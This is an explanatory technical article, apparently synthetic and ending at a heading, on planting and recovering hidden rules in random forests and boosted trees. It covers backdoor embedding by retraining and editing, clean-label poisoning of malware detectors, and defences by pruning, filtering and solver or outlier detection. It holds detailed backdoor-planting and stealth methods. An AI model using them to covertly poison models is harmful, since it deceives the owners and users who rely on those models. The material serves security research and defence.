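# Recovering hidden decision rules from trained tree ensembles, and how hard it is to compute them

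## Tree ensembles, the rules they hide, and the tools for finding them

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that predicts by combining the outputs of many decision trees. The two main kinds, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, are both common for data that come as a table, such as medical measurements, network traffic and soil surveys. A person can read any one of the trees, but the ensemble is harder to read because it can follow a decision rule that appears in none of them, such as "if these three measurements lie in these ranges, predict benign".

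Such a rule may come from the training data, or a person may have planted it: an attacker who wants a backdoor, an owner who wants a watermark that will identify stolen copies, or a doctor who wants the model to respect established medical knowledge. Planting a rule takes little computation, whereas recovering one from the finished model can take a great deal. This difference might protect the attacker's backdoor or the owner's watermark, but it might protect neither if their opponents never need to recover the full rule.

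### From one tree to many

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, which is a list of numbers called features. Each internal node compares one feature with a threshold ("is age at most 55?"), and the answer sends the input left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. The leading software libraries normally build trees with one feature per test (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019, *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*). Because each test limits the range of a single feature, the inputs that reach a given leaf fill a box. Every path from root to leaf is then an if-then rule, such as "if age is over 55 and blood pressure is at most 140, answer 'low risk'". A balanced tree of depth *d* has 2^*d* such paths.

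In a random forest, the learning algorithm grows each tree on a random part of the training data, and all trees count equally. In the simplest version, each leaf holds a label, and the forest picks the label with the most votes. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani use a version in which each leaf holds a probability for each label, and the forest averages these probabilities across trees. The two versions can give different results. If three trees give label 1 the probabilities 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, voting picks label 0 by two to one, but averaging picks label 1 because its mean probability is about 0.57.

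Boosting grows the trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, and adds up their scores. With two labels, the model commonly outputs label 1 when the sum is above zero, as in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016). The difference between forests and boosted trees matters little for analysis after training, because a forest's vote is also a sum, in which each tree adds one to the tally of the label it picks. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (2020) therefore treats both as additive ensembles.

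### A rule that no tree contains

An ensemble might have three trees and three features, *a*, *b* and *c*, each either 0 or 1. Each tree tests only one feature, different for each tree, and outputs its value. The ensemble outputs the majority value.

| *a* | *b* | *c* | Votes for 1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
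| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Whenever *a* and *b* are both 1, two trees vote 1 and *c* cannot change the result, so the ensemble obeys the rule "*a* and *b* imply 1". No tree contains that rule, since no tree tests more than one feature. Reading the trees one at a time is also misleading here. The tree that tests *a* contains the rule "*a* implies 1", which is false of the ensemble because the ensemble gives label 0 when *a* = 1 and the other two features are 0.

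When the trees' scores are summed, the sizes of the leaf values matter too. If each tree contributes +1 or −1, the model behaves exactly as in the table. If the leaves of the *c* tree are changed to +3 and −3, the label always equals *c*, and the rule "*a* and *b* imply 1" fails because 1 + 1 − 3 is negative. Both models have the same splits, so someone who looked only at the splits would see no difference.

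Each row of the table corresponds to a joint path, which combines one root-to-leaf path from every tree. Every input follows exactly one joint path. Here there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, few enough to list by hand, but each added tree multiplies the number. A hundred trees with 30 leaves each have up to 30^100 joint paths, or about 5 × 10^147. Ensembles of this size are not unusual. The test ensembles in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) ranged from 25 to 500 trees and from depth 3 to depth 8. For 25 balanced trees of depth 3, the count is 2^75, or about 4 × 10^22, and for 500 balanced trees of depth 8, it has more than 1,200 digits.

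These counts are upper limits. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani give the example of two one-split trees, where a path in one requires *x* ≤ 0 and a path in the other requires *x* > 5. No input can follow both, so only three of the four joint paths are feasible. How far such conflicts reduce the count depends on the number of features. A hundred trees with 30 leaves each contain 2,900 tests. If those tests fall evenly on four features, they divide each feature's range into at most 726 intervals. That leaves at most 726^4, or about 3 × 10^11, feasible joint paths. Spread evenly over ten features, the same tests leave up to 4 × 10^24. It may therefore be possible to list every feasible joint path for an ensemble that uses a handful of features, but not for one that uses hundreds of pixels.

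### What counts as a rule

A rule says that every input whose chosen features lie in given ranges receives a given label. In symbols:

$$\Big(\bigwedge_{i \in G} \; l_i \le x_i \le u_i\Big) \;\Rightarrow\; y$$

Here *G* is the set of chosen features, *l* and *u* are the lower and upper ends of each range, the large wedge means "and", and *y* is the label. The rule holds for an ensemble if the ensemble outputs *y* for every input inside the ranges, whether or not the input occurs in any dataset. Features outside *G* may take any value.

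A backdoor fits this form. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) describes the usual construction for images, in which the attacker overwrites a fixed region with a small patch of fixed pixel values that forces a target label whatever the rest of the image contains. Suppose a handwritten-digit classifier takes 28-by-28-pixel images, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A trigger of four white pixels near one corner becomes the rule "if these four pixels all lie between 0.99 and 1, answer 8", which restricts four features and leaves 780 free.

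A local robustness guarantee, which people want from a model, also has this form. It promises that the label of an input *x* stays the same as long as no feature moves by more than a margin *d*. Written as a rule, it puts every feature in *G*, gives feature *i* the range from *x*ᵢ − *d* to *x*ᵢ + *d*, and takes as its label whatever the ensemble outputs on *x*. A backdoor and a robustness guarantee differ in how many features the rule restricts, how tightly it restricts them, and what someone intended by it, though the intent is not visible in the ensemble.

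Researchers who explain individual predictions use a closely related concept called a sufficient reason, which is a set of an input's feature values that fixes the label whatever values the other features take. For the input with *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0 in the table, the values of *a* and *b* are a sufficient reason for label 1.

The tests along a joint path define a box, so each feasible joint path is a rule, though usually a long one with many features. A shorter rule holds for the ensemble exactly when every feasible joint path whose box overlaps the rule's box ends in the rule's label. For "*a* and *b* imply 1", only the last two rows of the table need checking, because fixing *a* and *b* makes one leaf in each of their trees unreachable. In a large ensemble, there may still be too many overlapping joint paths to list, in which case people use solvers.

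### What solvers take in and give back

A SAT solver takes a formula whose variables are true or false. It returns either values that make the formula true or the answer "unsatisfiable", which means that no such values exist. To check a rule, the user writes down the opposite of what the rule promises: the input meets the rule's condition, and the ensemble gives some other label. In the three-tree example the ensemble outputs 0 exactly when no two features are both 1, which gives the formula

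$$(\lnot a \lor \lnot b) \land (\lnot a \lor \lnot c) \land (\lnot b \lor \lnot c)$$

To test "*a* and *b* imply 1", the user adds the constraints that *a* and *b* are true. These contradict the first bracket, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves the rule. To test "*a* implies 1", the user adds only the constraint that *a* is true. The solver then returns *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0, an input that breaks the rule.

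An SMT solver accepts formulas that also contain arithmetic, which suits trees that compare measurements with thresholds. In an example from Kumar (2026), *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, a solver given the constraints *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 10 and *x*₁ < 0 can return *x*₁ = −1 and *x*₂ = 12. Kumar applied such a solver to boosted trees that predict where the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake, trained on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. One rule to check was that the model should not predict sliding at a site more than 2.5 km from the nearest free face (an open bank that the ground can move towards) with peak shaking below 0.35 g. The solver found an input that broke this rule, even though the model was right on 82.5% of cases. Only four sites in the training data met both conditions, so ordinary testing would have had almost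 no cases on which to check the rule.

A MILP solver minimises or maximises a quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. If no values satisfy the constraints, it reports that. Kantchelian and colleagues translate an ensemble into this form with one variable for each distinct test, equal to 1 if the test is true, and one for each leaf, equal to 1 if the input lands there. The constraints allow exactly one active leaf per tree and make it agree with the tests on its path. They also keep the tests consistent, so that if *x* < 3 holds, *x* < 5 must hold too. The ensemble's score is a weighted sum of the leaf variables. Kantchelian and colleagues used this encoding to find the smallest change to an input that alters its label, but it can also check a rule if we fix the rule's features and minimise the score. In the three-tree example, with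 leaves of ±1 and both *a* and *b* at 1, the lowest score is 1, so label 1 is certain. If the *c* tree's leaves are ±3 instead, the lowest score is −1, so the rule fails.

All three translations avoid writing out the joint paths. *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges* (2019) states that the formula in an SMT encoding grows in proportion to the total number of paths in the individual trees. That total doubles when every tree becomes one level deeper, but it grows only linearly with the number of trees. A hundred trees with 30 leaves each have 3,000 such paths, which give a formula of modest size for a modern solver. The solver must still rule out the 10^147 combinations of these paths by inference and search, and the time this takes is hard to predict from the size of the formula.

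### Kinds of difficulty

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the worst-case number of steps grows with the length of the input, here the size of the written-out ensemble. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of that length. Computing an ensemble's label for one example takes polynomial time, since it only requires following one path down each tree.

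NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short proof checkable in polynomial time. "Does any input receive label 1?" is in NP because such an input is itself the proof. coNP is the class of questions for which a "no" has a short proof of this kind. "Does the ensemble obey this rule?" is in coNP because one input that breaks the rule proves the "no", while proving a "yes" may require an argument about every overlapping joint path. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. coNP-completeness is defined the same way for coNP. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding an input with a positive score is NP-complete for tree ensembles.

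Both questions assume that the rule or the label is already given. A user who suspects a backdoor has to ask whether there exists a trigger such that, for all inputs carrying it, the model answers *j*. Theorists place such exists-forall questions at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes with NP and coNP on its first level. A proposed trigger may be short, but it is not a quickly checkable proof, because checking it means answering a coNP question. Wurm proved that this trigger problem is complete for the second level for neural networks with the common ReLU activation, when the position of the patch is known and its values come from a finite list. For tree ensembles, the problem is no harder than the second level, because guessing the trigger again leaves a coNP question. Wurm's proof that the problem is as hard as any on that level does not automatically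 carry over to trees.

Every conclusion here that a polynomial-time algorithm is impossible depends on the unproven conjecture that P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, differs from NP. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that solves 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete form of the satisfiability problem, in less than exponential time. This refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP. Root.cz notes in *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* that the algorithm is not polynomial and that P versus NP remains open.

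Completeness also describes the worst case. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow observes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that P could differ from NP while SAT solvers work perfectly well on the problems people care about. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives an example from route planning, which is NP-complete in general. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Researchers eventually proved that no shorter one existed, but the proof took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by a single computer. A trained forest is likewise one particular instance, and a hardness theorem does not settle how much computation it will take to analyse.

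### Detecting, extracting and removing

People who write about backdoors often conflate detection, extraction and removal, which have different requirements. Detection means deciding whether an ensemble contains a planted rule, or whether a particular input triggers one. Extraction means stating a rule that the ensemble follows, with its features, ranges and label. Removal means changing the ensemble so that it no longer follows the rule, preferably without harming its other predictions. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021), for example, combines the first two when it presents a tool that can "detect" an attack on a random forest by extracting the planted knowledge.

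Extraction can lead to detection, but either can succeed without the other. A monitor might flag an input because it takes an unusual joint path, which would give the user reason to suspect a trigger without showing which features form it. Conversely, a solver could extract "*a* and *b* imply 1" from the three-tree ensemble, and the rule would be correct although nobody planted it. Five more rules on two features hold for the same ensemble, such as "if *b* and *c* are both 0, the output is 0", and an enormous number of rules hold for a larger one. To call one of them planted, the user needs evidence from outside the formula, for example that the rule contradicts medical knowledge or that no untampered training data would have produced it.

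Removal may need neither, since a user with trustworthy data can train a new ensemble and discard the old one without learning whether it had a backdoor. Editing the existing model is riskier, even for someone who knows the rule. Suppose the user wants to break "*a* and *b* imply 1" and makes the *a* tree always output 0. The input with only *a* and *b* at 1 now receives label 0, as intended, but so does the input with only *a* and *c* at 1, which the user did not mean to change. Wurm, again for neural networks, treats removing a watermark and repairing a faulty model as separate problems from finding a trigger, because they involve changes to the model's parameters instead of its inputs.

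An owner who planted a watermark has an easier task than any of these, because they already know the rule. They can test a suspected copy by giving it inputs that satisfy the rule's conditions and checking the labels it returns.

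## Experiments that plant a rule in an ensemble

Anyone who wants an ensemble to obey a chosen rule can change its training data or its trees. In *Embedding and Extraction of Knowledge in Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Huang, Zhao and Huang (2020) describe an algorithm for each approach and test both on random forests. The algorithms work the same way whether the rule is a backdoor or a piece of medical knowledge.

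Huang and colleagues judge an embedding by three criteria. Preservation means that the changed forest's accuracy on ordinary test data stays within a user-set tolerance of the original's. Verifiability means that the planted rule works every time. They test this by moving the rule's features in each test input to the nearest values that satisfy the rule, and they require the changed forest to give the rule's label on all of the resulting inputs. Stealth means that the changed forest is hard to tell from the original. A doctor who adds medical knowledge needs only preservation and verifiability, but an attacker also needs stealth.

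Preservation and verifiability are percentages that anyone with the test data can compute. Stealth has no agreed measure, so Huang and colleagues argue for it by pointing to particular attempts at detection that fail or take a lot of computation. This evidence is weaker because someone may later try a better method.

### Which paths have to change

Both algorithms begin with a single tree and sort its root-to-leaf paths into three groups by their relation to the rule. Non-overlapping paths test none of the rule's features. Consistent paths test at least one of those features but allow the values that the rule requires. Contradicting paths include a test that no input satisfying the rule can pass.

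An input that satisfies the rule cannot follow a contradictory path. The tree therefore gives every such input the rule's label if all non-overlapping and consistent paths end in that label. Huang and colleagues call a path in either group "unlearned" if it ends in a different label. Embedding the rule means getting rid of all the unlearned paths.

Their worked example uses the Iris dataset, which lists petal and sepal measurements for three species of iris: setosa, versicolor and virginica. The rule to plant is "if sepal width is 2.5 and petal width is 0.7, answer versicolor". The original tree has eight paths:

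| Petal length | Petal width | Sepal width | Label | Relation to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2.6 | any | any | setosa | no overlap |
| 2.6 to 4.95 | up to 1.65 | any | versicolor | consistent |
| over 4.95 | up to 1.55 | any | virginica | consistent |
| 2.6 to 4.95 | 1.65 to 1.75 | any | virginica | contradictory |
| over 4.95 | 1.55 to 1.75 | any | versicolor | contradictory |
| over 4.85 | over 1.75 | any | virginica | contradictory |
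| 2.6 to 4.85 | over 1.75 | up to 3.1 | virginica | contradictory |
| 2.6 to 4.85 | over 1.75 | over 3.1 | versicolor | contradictory |

The five contradictory paths all require a petal width above 1.55, so a flower with a petal width of 0.7 cannot follow them, and their labels don't need to change. The path for medium-length, narrow petals already ends in versicolor. That leaves two unlearned paths, one ending in setosa and one in virginica. For instance, a flower with a sepal width of 2.5, a petal width of 0.7 and a petal length of 2 satisfies the rule but gets the label setosa.

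### Retraining and editing

The first algorithm removes unlearned paths by retraining. For each one, it picks a random training example that follows the path, changes the example's features to satisfy the rule, gives it the rule's label and adds it to the training data. It then regrows the tree and checks it for unlearned paths. It repeats this until none are left or it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

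Huang and colleagues call this the "black-box" method, meaning that its user can view the trained model but has no access to the training algorithm. In most writing on machine-learning security, a black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Retraining requires far more access, because the user must read every path of a tree and then have the tree grown again from altered data. In a random forest, the method also adds the new examples after the learning algorithm has drawn each tree's random sample, so that they reach the intended trees, which someone who only contributes data to a shared training set cannot ensure.

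The second algorithm, the "white-box" method, edits the finished tree and needs no training data. At a chosen point, it inserts two tests on one of the rule's features, which together check whether the value lies inside the rule's range. If it does, the input goes to a new leaf with the rule's label. Otherwise, it continues to the part of the tree that was already there. In the Iris tree, the algorithm could insert these tests on petal width just above the setosa leaf. Short-petalled flowers with a petal width very close to 0.7 would then be labelled versicolor, and all other short-petalled flowers would still be labelled setosa.

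This edit leaves out sepal width, so the tree now follows a broader rule than intended. The algorithm allows this to keep the edits small, and depends on the other trees in the forest to limit the damage.

The algorithm chooses where to make an edit by starting at the leaf of an unlearned path and climbing towards the root. It keeps climbing as long as every path through the current node is unlearned and the part of the tree below has not already tested all of the rule's features. It then randomly picks one of the nodes it passed. An edit higher up fixes more paths at once, and pruning is less likely to remove it. But if the edit is so high that it sits above a contradictory path, it changes how the tree handles ordinary inputs and can place incompatible tests on the same path.

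Editing can take far less work than retraining. A single tree trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, had an average of 3,130 unlearned paths. Editing dealt with them in an average of 3.6 edits, whereas retraining added 3,393 examples.

### Why embedding takes polynomial time

Both algorithms work on one tree at a time, which avoids the enormous number of joint paths. A tree has only as many paths as leaves, and comparing a path with a rule means comparing ranges of numbers. Editing processes each unlearned path at most once and climbs no higher than the root. Retraining adds one example per unlearned path in each round, growing a tree takes polynomial time, and the user limits the number of rounds.

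By the same reasoning, each rule increases the tree's depth by at most two. An edit adds two tests to the paths that run through it, and the algorithm does not edit any path twice for the same rule.

Planting a rule in a forest of *n* trees that decides by vote requires changing only ⌊*n*/2⌋ + 1 trees, which is 101 out of 200. If each of those 101 trees gives the rule's label to every input that satisfies the rule, the other 99 cannot outvote them. The changed trees do not need to contain the whole rule. Some can check only petal width and others only sepal width, because an input that satisfies the full rule meets both conditions and so gets all 101 votes.

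Dividing the rule in this way also protects ordinary inputs. If a rule's three conditions are split evenly among the 101 changed trees, an ordinary input that meets one condition can reach a planted leaf in about 34 trees, while the other 166 vote as they did before. In a single tree, meeting that one condition could decide the answer.

The argument depends on every tree having an equal vote, so changing a bare majority of the trees may not be enough in a boosted ensemble, where leaf values differ in size. Huang and colleagues state that editing also applies to boosted trees, but their experiments cover only random forests. For forests that predict a number by averaging, they say that every tree must be changed.

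Editing guarantees verifiability, the only one of the three criteria that either method guarantees. The edited forest follows the rule on every possible input, while the criterion requires this only for the altered test inputs. Retraining doesn't guarantee verifiability, because a tree can change greatly when its training data change, and new unlearned paths may keep appearing until the rounds run out. Neither method guarantees preservation, and no method could do so for every rule. If a rule covers half of the test inputs and gives most of them the wrong label, any forest that obeys it will be inaccurate.

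### Results on six datasets

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithms on six datasets, which range from 112 training examples with 4 features (Iris) to 60,000 with 784 (MNIST). The others concern breast tumours, RNA sequences (Cod-RNA), faults in electric motors (Sensorless) and malware on Windows computers. For each dataset they generated 20 rules by choosing features, values and a label at random, and averaged the results. All the experiments ran on a PC with 16 GB of memory.

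The table gives their results for planting one rule in a forest. "Rule followed before" is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that the original forest already labeled as the rule requires.

| Dataset | Trees | Rule followed before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after editing | Editing time (s) | Retraining time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 100 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 0.06 | 0.12 |
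| Breast Cancer | 200 | 47.5% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 0.56 | 1.5 |
| Cod-RNA | 100 | 30.5% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 49 | 383 |
| MNIST | 200 | 9.6% | 94.3% | 94.3% | 1,831 | 15,261 |
| Sensorless | 200 | 9.2% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 173 | 1,001 |
| Microsoft Malware | 300 | 56.2% | 71.0% | 71.0% | 489 | 1,289 |

After either method, the forests followed the rule on 100% of the inputs that satisfied it. Retraining lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. For a single MNIST tree, editing took 18 seconds and retraining took 255. Editing the MNIST forest took 1,831 seconds, almost exactly 101 times as long as editing the single tree, which is consistent with the program editing 101 trees one after another. Huang and colleagues suggest processing the trees in parallel to save time.

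They also compared forests with single trees over 500 random choices of data and rule, and found that accuracy varied much less in forests. This supports the idea that voting dilutes the side effects of a broad edit.

The test of preservation was fairly lenient, because random rules with exact values describe combinations that ordinary data seldom contain. One MNIST rule planted for a later experiment required brightness values of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4 in three pixels near the bottom edge, where most digit images are black. A forest that follows such a rule would almost never apply it to a normal image. This suits backdoors, whose triggers are supposed to be rare, but a rule that encodes medical knowledge is useful only if it applies to actual patients.

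On Sensorless, retraining made the forest follow a single planted rule every time, but with nine rules the success rate fell to 88.9%. On the malware data, the rate with nine rules was still 99.8%. Editing had a 100% success rate throughout, as guaranteed.

Editing lost most of its speed advantage, though. Planting nine rules on Sensorless took 16,583 seconds by editing, about 96 times as long as planting one, and 21,024 seconds by retraining. This is probably because each edit creates two routes into the old part of the tree, one for values below the range and one for values above it. The number of paths in that part more than doubles, and another rule can double it again. The polynomial bound is therefore reassuring for one rule or a few, but it does not show that planting many rules would be fast.

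The code is public under the name EKiML, and *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* explains how to install and run it.

### Using an embedding to make a forest more robust

Huang and colleagues also used both methods for a benign purpose, to enforce local robustness around particular training examples. They chose 200 examples from each dataset, generated many random variations of each within the chosen margin (50,000, for instance), and measured how often the label stayed the same.

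The original forests kept the label for between 72.5% and 95.6% of the variations, depending on the dataset. Retraining raised this to between 93.2% and 100%, and editing raised it to 100% on all six datasets. Random sampling could miss a rare exception, but editing is designed to cover the whole range. Retraining is less effective here because it adds individual examples, and how far their influence extends depends on the learning algorithm.

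Unlike random rules, these rules cover regions where real data lie, and editing reduced accuracy from 71.0% to 69.4% on the malware data, from 95.2% to 94.7% on breast cancer, and by no more than 0.1 points elsewhere. Each rule protects only one example, and the running time grew quickly with nine rules, so the approach seems practical for a few important cases but not for a whole training set. Huang and colleagues recommend it for the same limited use and acknowledge that training methods designed for robust trees are a more efficient way to improve a model overall.

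### Attempts to prune the rule away

Pruning simplifies a tree by removing branches that contribute little to its accuracy, so it might remove a planted rule by accident. Huang and colleagues tried reduced-error pruning, which uses separate clean data to decide which branches to replace with leaves. Rules planted by editing still worked on 100% of inputs in all six forests. Rules planted by retraining weakened on four datasets, most of all on Sensorless (to 88.6% success) and MNIST (to 94.8%). The researchers attribute the edits' survival to their position, which tends to be well above the leaves, where collapsing the tree would also destroy useful branches.

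A different kind of pruning worked much better in an earlier study, *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019). Bachl, Hartl and colleagues trained forests of 100 trees to recognise attacks in network traffic, using data that contained a backdoor. The trigger was a slight variation in a packet-header value that normally stays constant within a connection. The forests classified all attack traffic with this variation as harmless, while their ordinary accuracy was 99.0% on one dataset and 99.7% on the other.

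Bachl and colleagues then removed the leaves that clean data reached least often, reasoning that a backdoor depends on leaves that normal traffic rarely reaches. On the first dataset, the backdoor's success fell almost to zero, and ordinary accuracy stayed above 99% even with 90% of the leaves removed. On the second, about 30% of the triggered attacks still went undetected. That dataset contained more normal connections with the same variation, so pruning could not cleanly separate the backdoor from normal traffic.

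Huang and colleagues do not report testing this kind of pruning on their edited forests. It might well work, because ordinary inputs seldom reach the leaf that an edit adds. Their result therefore shows that a planted rule can survive routine simplification, but not that it would survive pruning aimed at backdoors.

Editing may also leave visible signs. In the single-tree experiments, it increased the depth from 20 to 22 on four of the six datasets. Someone with white-box access could notice if just over half of the trees in a forest exceeded a common depth limit, or contained very narrow ranges for the same few features. Huang and colleagues' outlier tests were also good at flagging inputs that trigger a planted rule. They argue that the rule is stealthy mainly because it is hard to extract.

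### Backdoors in malware detectors and other tree models

Huang and colleagues assume in their algorithms that the person planting the rule controls the forest. Security researchers often study a weaker attacker, who can only slip altered examples into the victim's training data. They have shown that such an attacker can often still plant a rule.

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) reports an attack on a malware detector with 100 boosted trees. The altered training examples came from harmless programs and kept their correct labels, so checking the labels would not have exposed them. They made up 1% of the 600,000 examples, and the trigger used 8 of 2,351 features. The poisoned detector caught fewer than 3% of the triggered malware samples that the clean detector had recognised. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage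 points on average.

Attacks on other kinds of data have had similar success. *CatBack* (2025) planted backdoors in XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program, using two tabular datasets. The backdoors worked on 94% to 99% of triggered inputs when 1% of the training data was poisoned, and on more than 99% when 10% was. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) used a small white square as the trigger for 100-tree random forests. With 5% of the training images altered and relabelled, the trigger worked on 100% of handwritten digits and 99.2% of clothing images. Accuracy on images without the trigger fell by no more than 0.7 points at any poisoning level tested.

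These success rates come from test sets, so they do not prove that the models always obey the planted rule. An attacker who needs to get one malicious file past a detector may not need that proof, but an owner who wants to prove that a model is theirs, or a doctor who wants a guarantee, has more reason to prefer editing.

Poisoning does not always work, however. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) attacked boosted-tree detectors trained on malware data from 2018 and 2024, again poisoning 1% of the training data. On the 2024 data, the success rate ranged from 3% to 17% when they altered randomly chosen harmless files, and from 67% to 99% when they selected the files more carefully. They altered lists of features and did not build working programs, so these figures do not reflect the constraints a real attacker would face.

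Utomo and colleagues also tested how many of the poisoned examples a standard outlier filter would catch before training, and found that it can miss most of them even when the backdoor is effective. For two of the most effective triggers, with success rates of about 99%, the filter caught almost all the poisoned examples. Another trigger was nearly as effective on the 2024 data, at 98.9%, but the filter caught only 10% of its examples. A trigger chosen the same way on the 2018 data succeeded 79% of the time, and the filter caught about 1% of its examples.

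A more elaborate filter, described in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), did better against earlier attacks. It groups similar harmless examples, assumes that the largest group is clean, and gradually adds the groups that best fit a model trained on the data accepted so far. It discards the last 20% of the groups. In botnet traffic detection, this reduced the backdoor's success rate to between 0% and 6.45%, but it also lowered ordinary performance somewhat, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) averaging between 86% and 97%. Keeping the suspicious groups but overwriting their most important features gave boosted trees F1 scores of 91% to 95%, and the backdoor succeeded up to 11% of the time.

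If the defender knows which examples are poisoned, removal can be even simpler. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025) describes a way to add or delete training examples without retraining a boosted model from scratch. Adding poisoned examples to a clean model created a backdoor that worked 100% of the time, and deleting them returned the backdoor's success rate to the clean model's level.

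Filtering and deletion both require the training data, so a user who receives only a finished model cannot apply them. If someone planted the rule by editing the trees, there are no poisoned examples to find.

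## Experiments that recover a planted rule with a solver

A user who receives only a finished forest has to search the trees themselves for a planted rule. Huang and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The exact method searches the whole forest, but the formula it needs can be too large to write down. The practical method starts from inputs that the forest handles unusually, and this is the one they tested on all six datasets.

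### Searching the whole forest

The exact method looks for a set of features *G*′, and a value *b*ᵢ for each of them, that together force a label *y*. With the quantifiers written out, the condition is

$$\exists b\;\forall x:\;\Big(\bigwedge_{i\in G'} b_i-\varepsilon\le x_i\le b_i+\varepsilon\Big)\Rightarrow\bigvee_{\sigma\in\Sigma(M,y)}\mathrm{pre}(\sigma)$$

Here Σ(*M*, *y*) is the set of joint paths in forest *M* that end in label *y*, ⋁ means "or", pre(σ) is all the tests along σ, and ε is a small tolerance. The solver chooses both the features and their values. The program first looks for a single feature that forces *y*. If there is none, it tries another label or allows one more feature, and it stops at the first success.

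Huang and colleagues illustrate this with the Iris tree they retrained after planting "if sepal width is 2.5 and petal width is 0.7, answer versicolor". That tree answers setosa whenever the petal width is at most 0.65, and versicolor whenever it is between 0.65 and 1.05, regardless of the other measurements, so a search that begins with one feature would succeed immediately. If it tried setosa first, it could return "if petal width is 0.3, answer setosa", which the tree learned from real flowers. If it tried versicolor first, it could return a petal width of 0.7, but also 0.9. Neither answer involves sepal width, even though Huang and colleagues state that the recovered set must include all the features of the planted rule. The exact method guarantees a rule that the model obeys, but that rule may not be the planted one.

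The bigger obstacle is the size of the formula. To write it, a program has to list every joint path that ends in *y*, and the number of joint paths can grow exponentially with the number of trees. In *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2022) counted the joint paths in small boosted ensembles trained on California house prices, with eight features and trees of depth at most 5. Six trees had 62,248 joint paths, seven had 173,826 and eight had 385,214. Conflicts between tests ruled out nearly all of the roughly 10^12 combinations that eight full trees of that depth could have, but the count still more than doubled with each added tree.

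The solver encodings described earlier avoid this growth, but with a shorter formula the solver would still have to answer an exists-forall question. Huang and colleagues instead chose a method that examines only a few joint paths.

### Flagging suspicious inputs

The practical method assumes that inputs carrying a trigger are outliers in how the forest processes them. Huang and colleagues measure this with two scores adapted from work on neural networks.

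One score measures how divided the vote is:

$$\mathrm{loss}(M,x)=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}\big(T_i(x),M(x)\big)$$

The forest has *n* trees, and the indicator 𝕀 is 1 if tree *i* picks the same label as the forest and 0 otherwise. The loss is therefore the share of trees that disagree with the forest's label. The user flags an input if its loss exceeds the average loss on clean test data by at least a chosen amount. An attacker is expected to change as little as possible, so a planted rule will tend to win the vote by a narrow margin. If the attacker edits 101 of 200 trees and the other 99 disagree, the loss is 0.495, just below the maximum of 0.5 for two labels.

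The other score, called activation similarity, measures how familiar an input's joint path is:

$$\mathrm{AS}(M,x,D)=\max_{\substack{x'\in D\\ M(x')=M(x)}} S\big(\sigma_M(x),\sigma_M(x')\big)$$

*D* is the clean training data, σ_M is an input's joint path, and *S* is the similarity of two joint paths, from 0 to 1, which we can think of as the share of trees in which both inputs reach the same leaf. The user flags an input if its highest similarity to any training example with the same predicted label is below a threshold. In the three-tree example, suppose the only training example with label 1 has *a*, *b* and *c* all equal to 1. An input with *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0 also gets label 1, but it shares only two of the three leaves, so its score is 2/3.

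An attacker would find it hard to evade both scores at once. Editing more than a bare majority of the trees makes the vote less divided, but each additional edited tree can send triggered inputs to another leaf that few training examples reach, which makes their joint path less like those of the training examples.

Huang and colleagues measured each score by the area under its ROC curve, which is the probability that a random triggered input looks more suspicious than a random clean one. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They report very high areas for both scores.

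Even with a high area under the ROC curve, a user can get many false alarms if triggers are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 carries the trigger, and a threshold flags 99% of triggered inputs and 1% of clean ones. Out of a million inputs, the user would flag 99 triggered ones and 9,999 clean ones.

### Why the trees help

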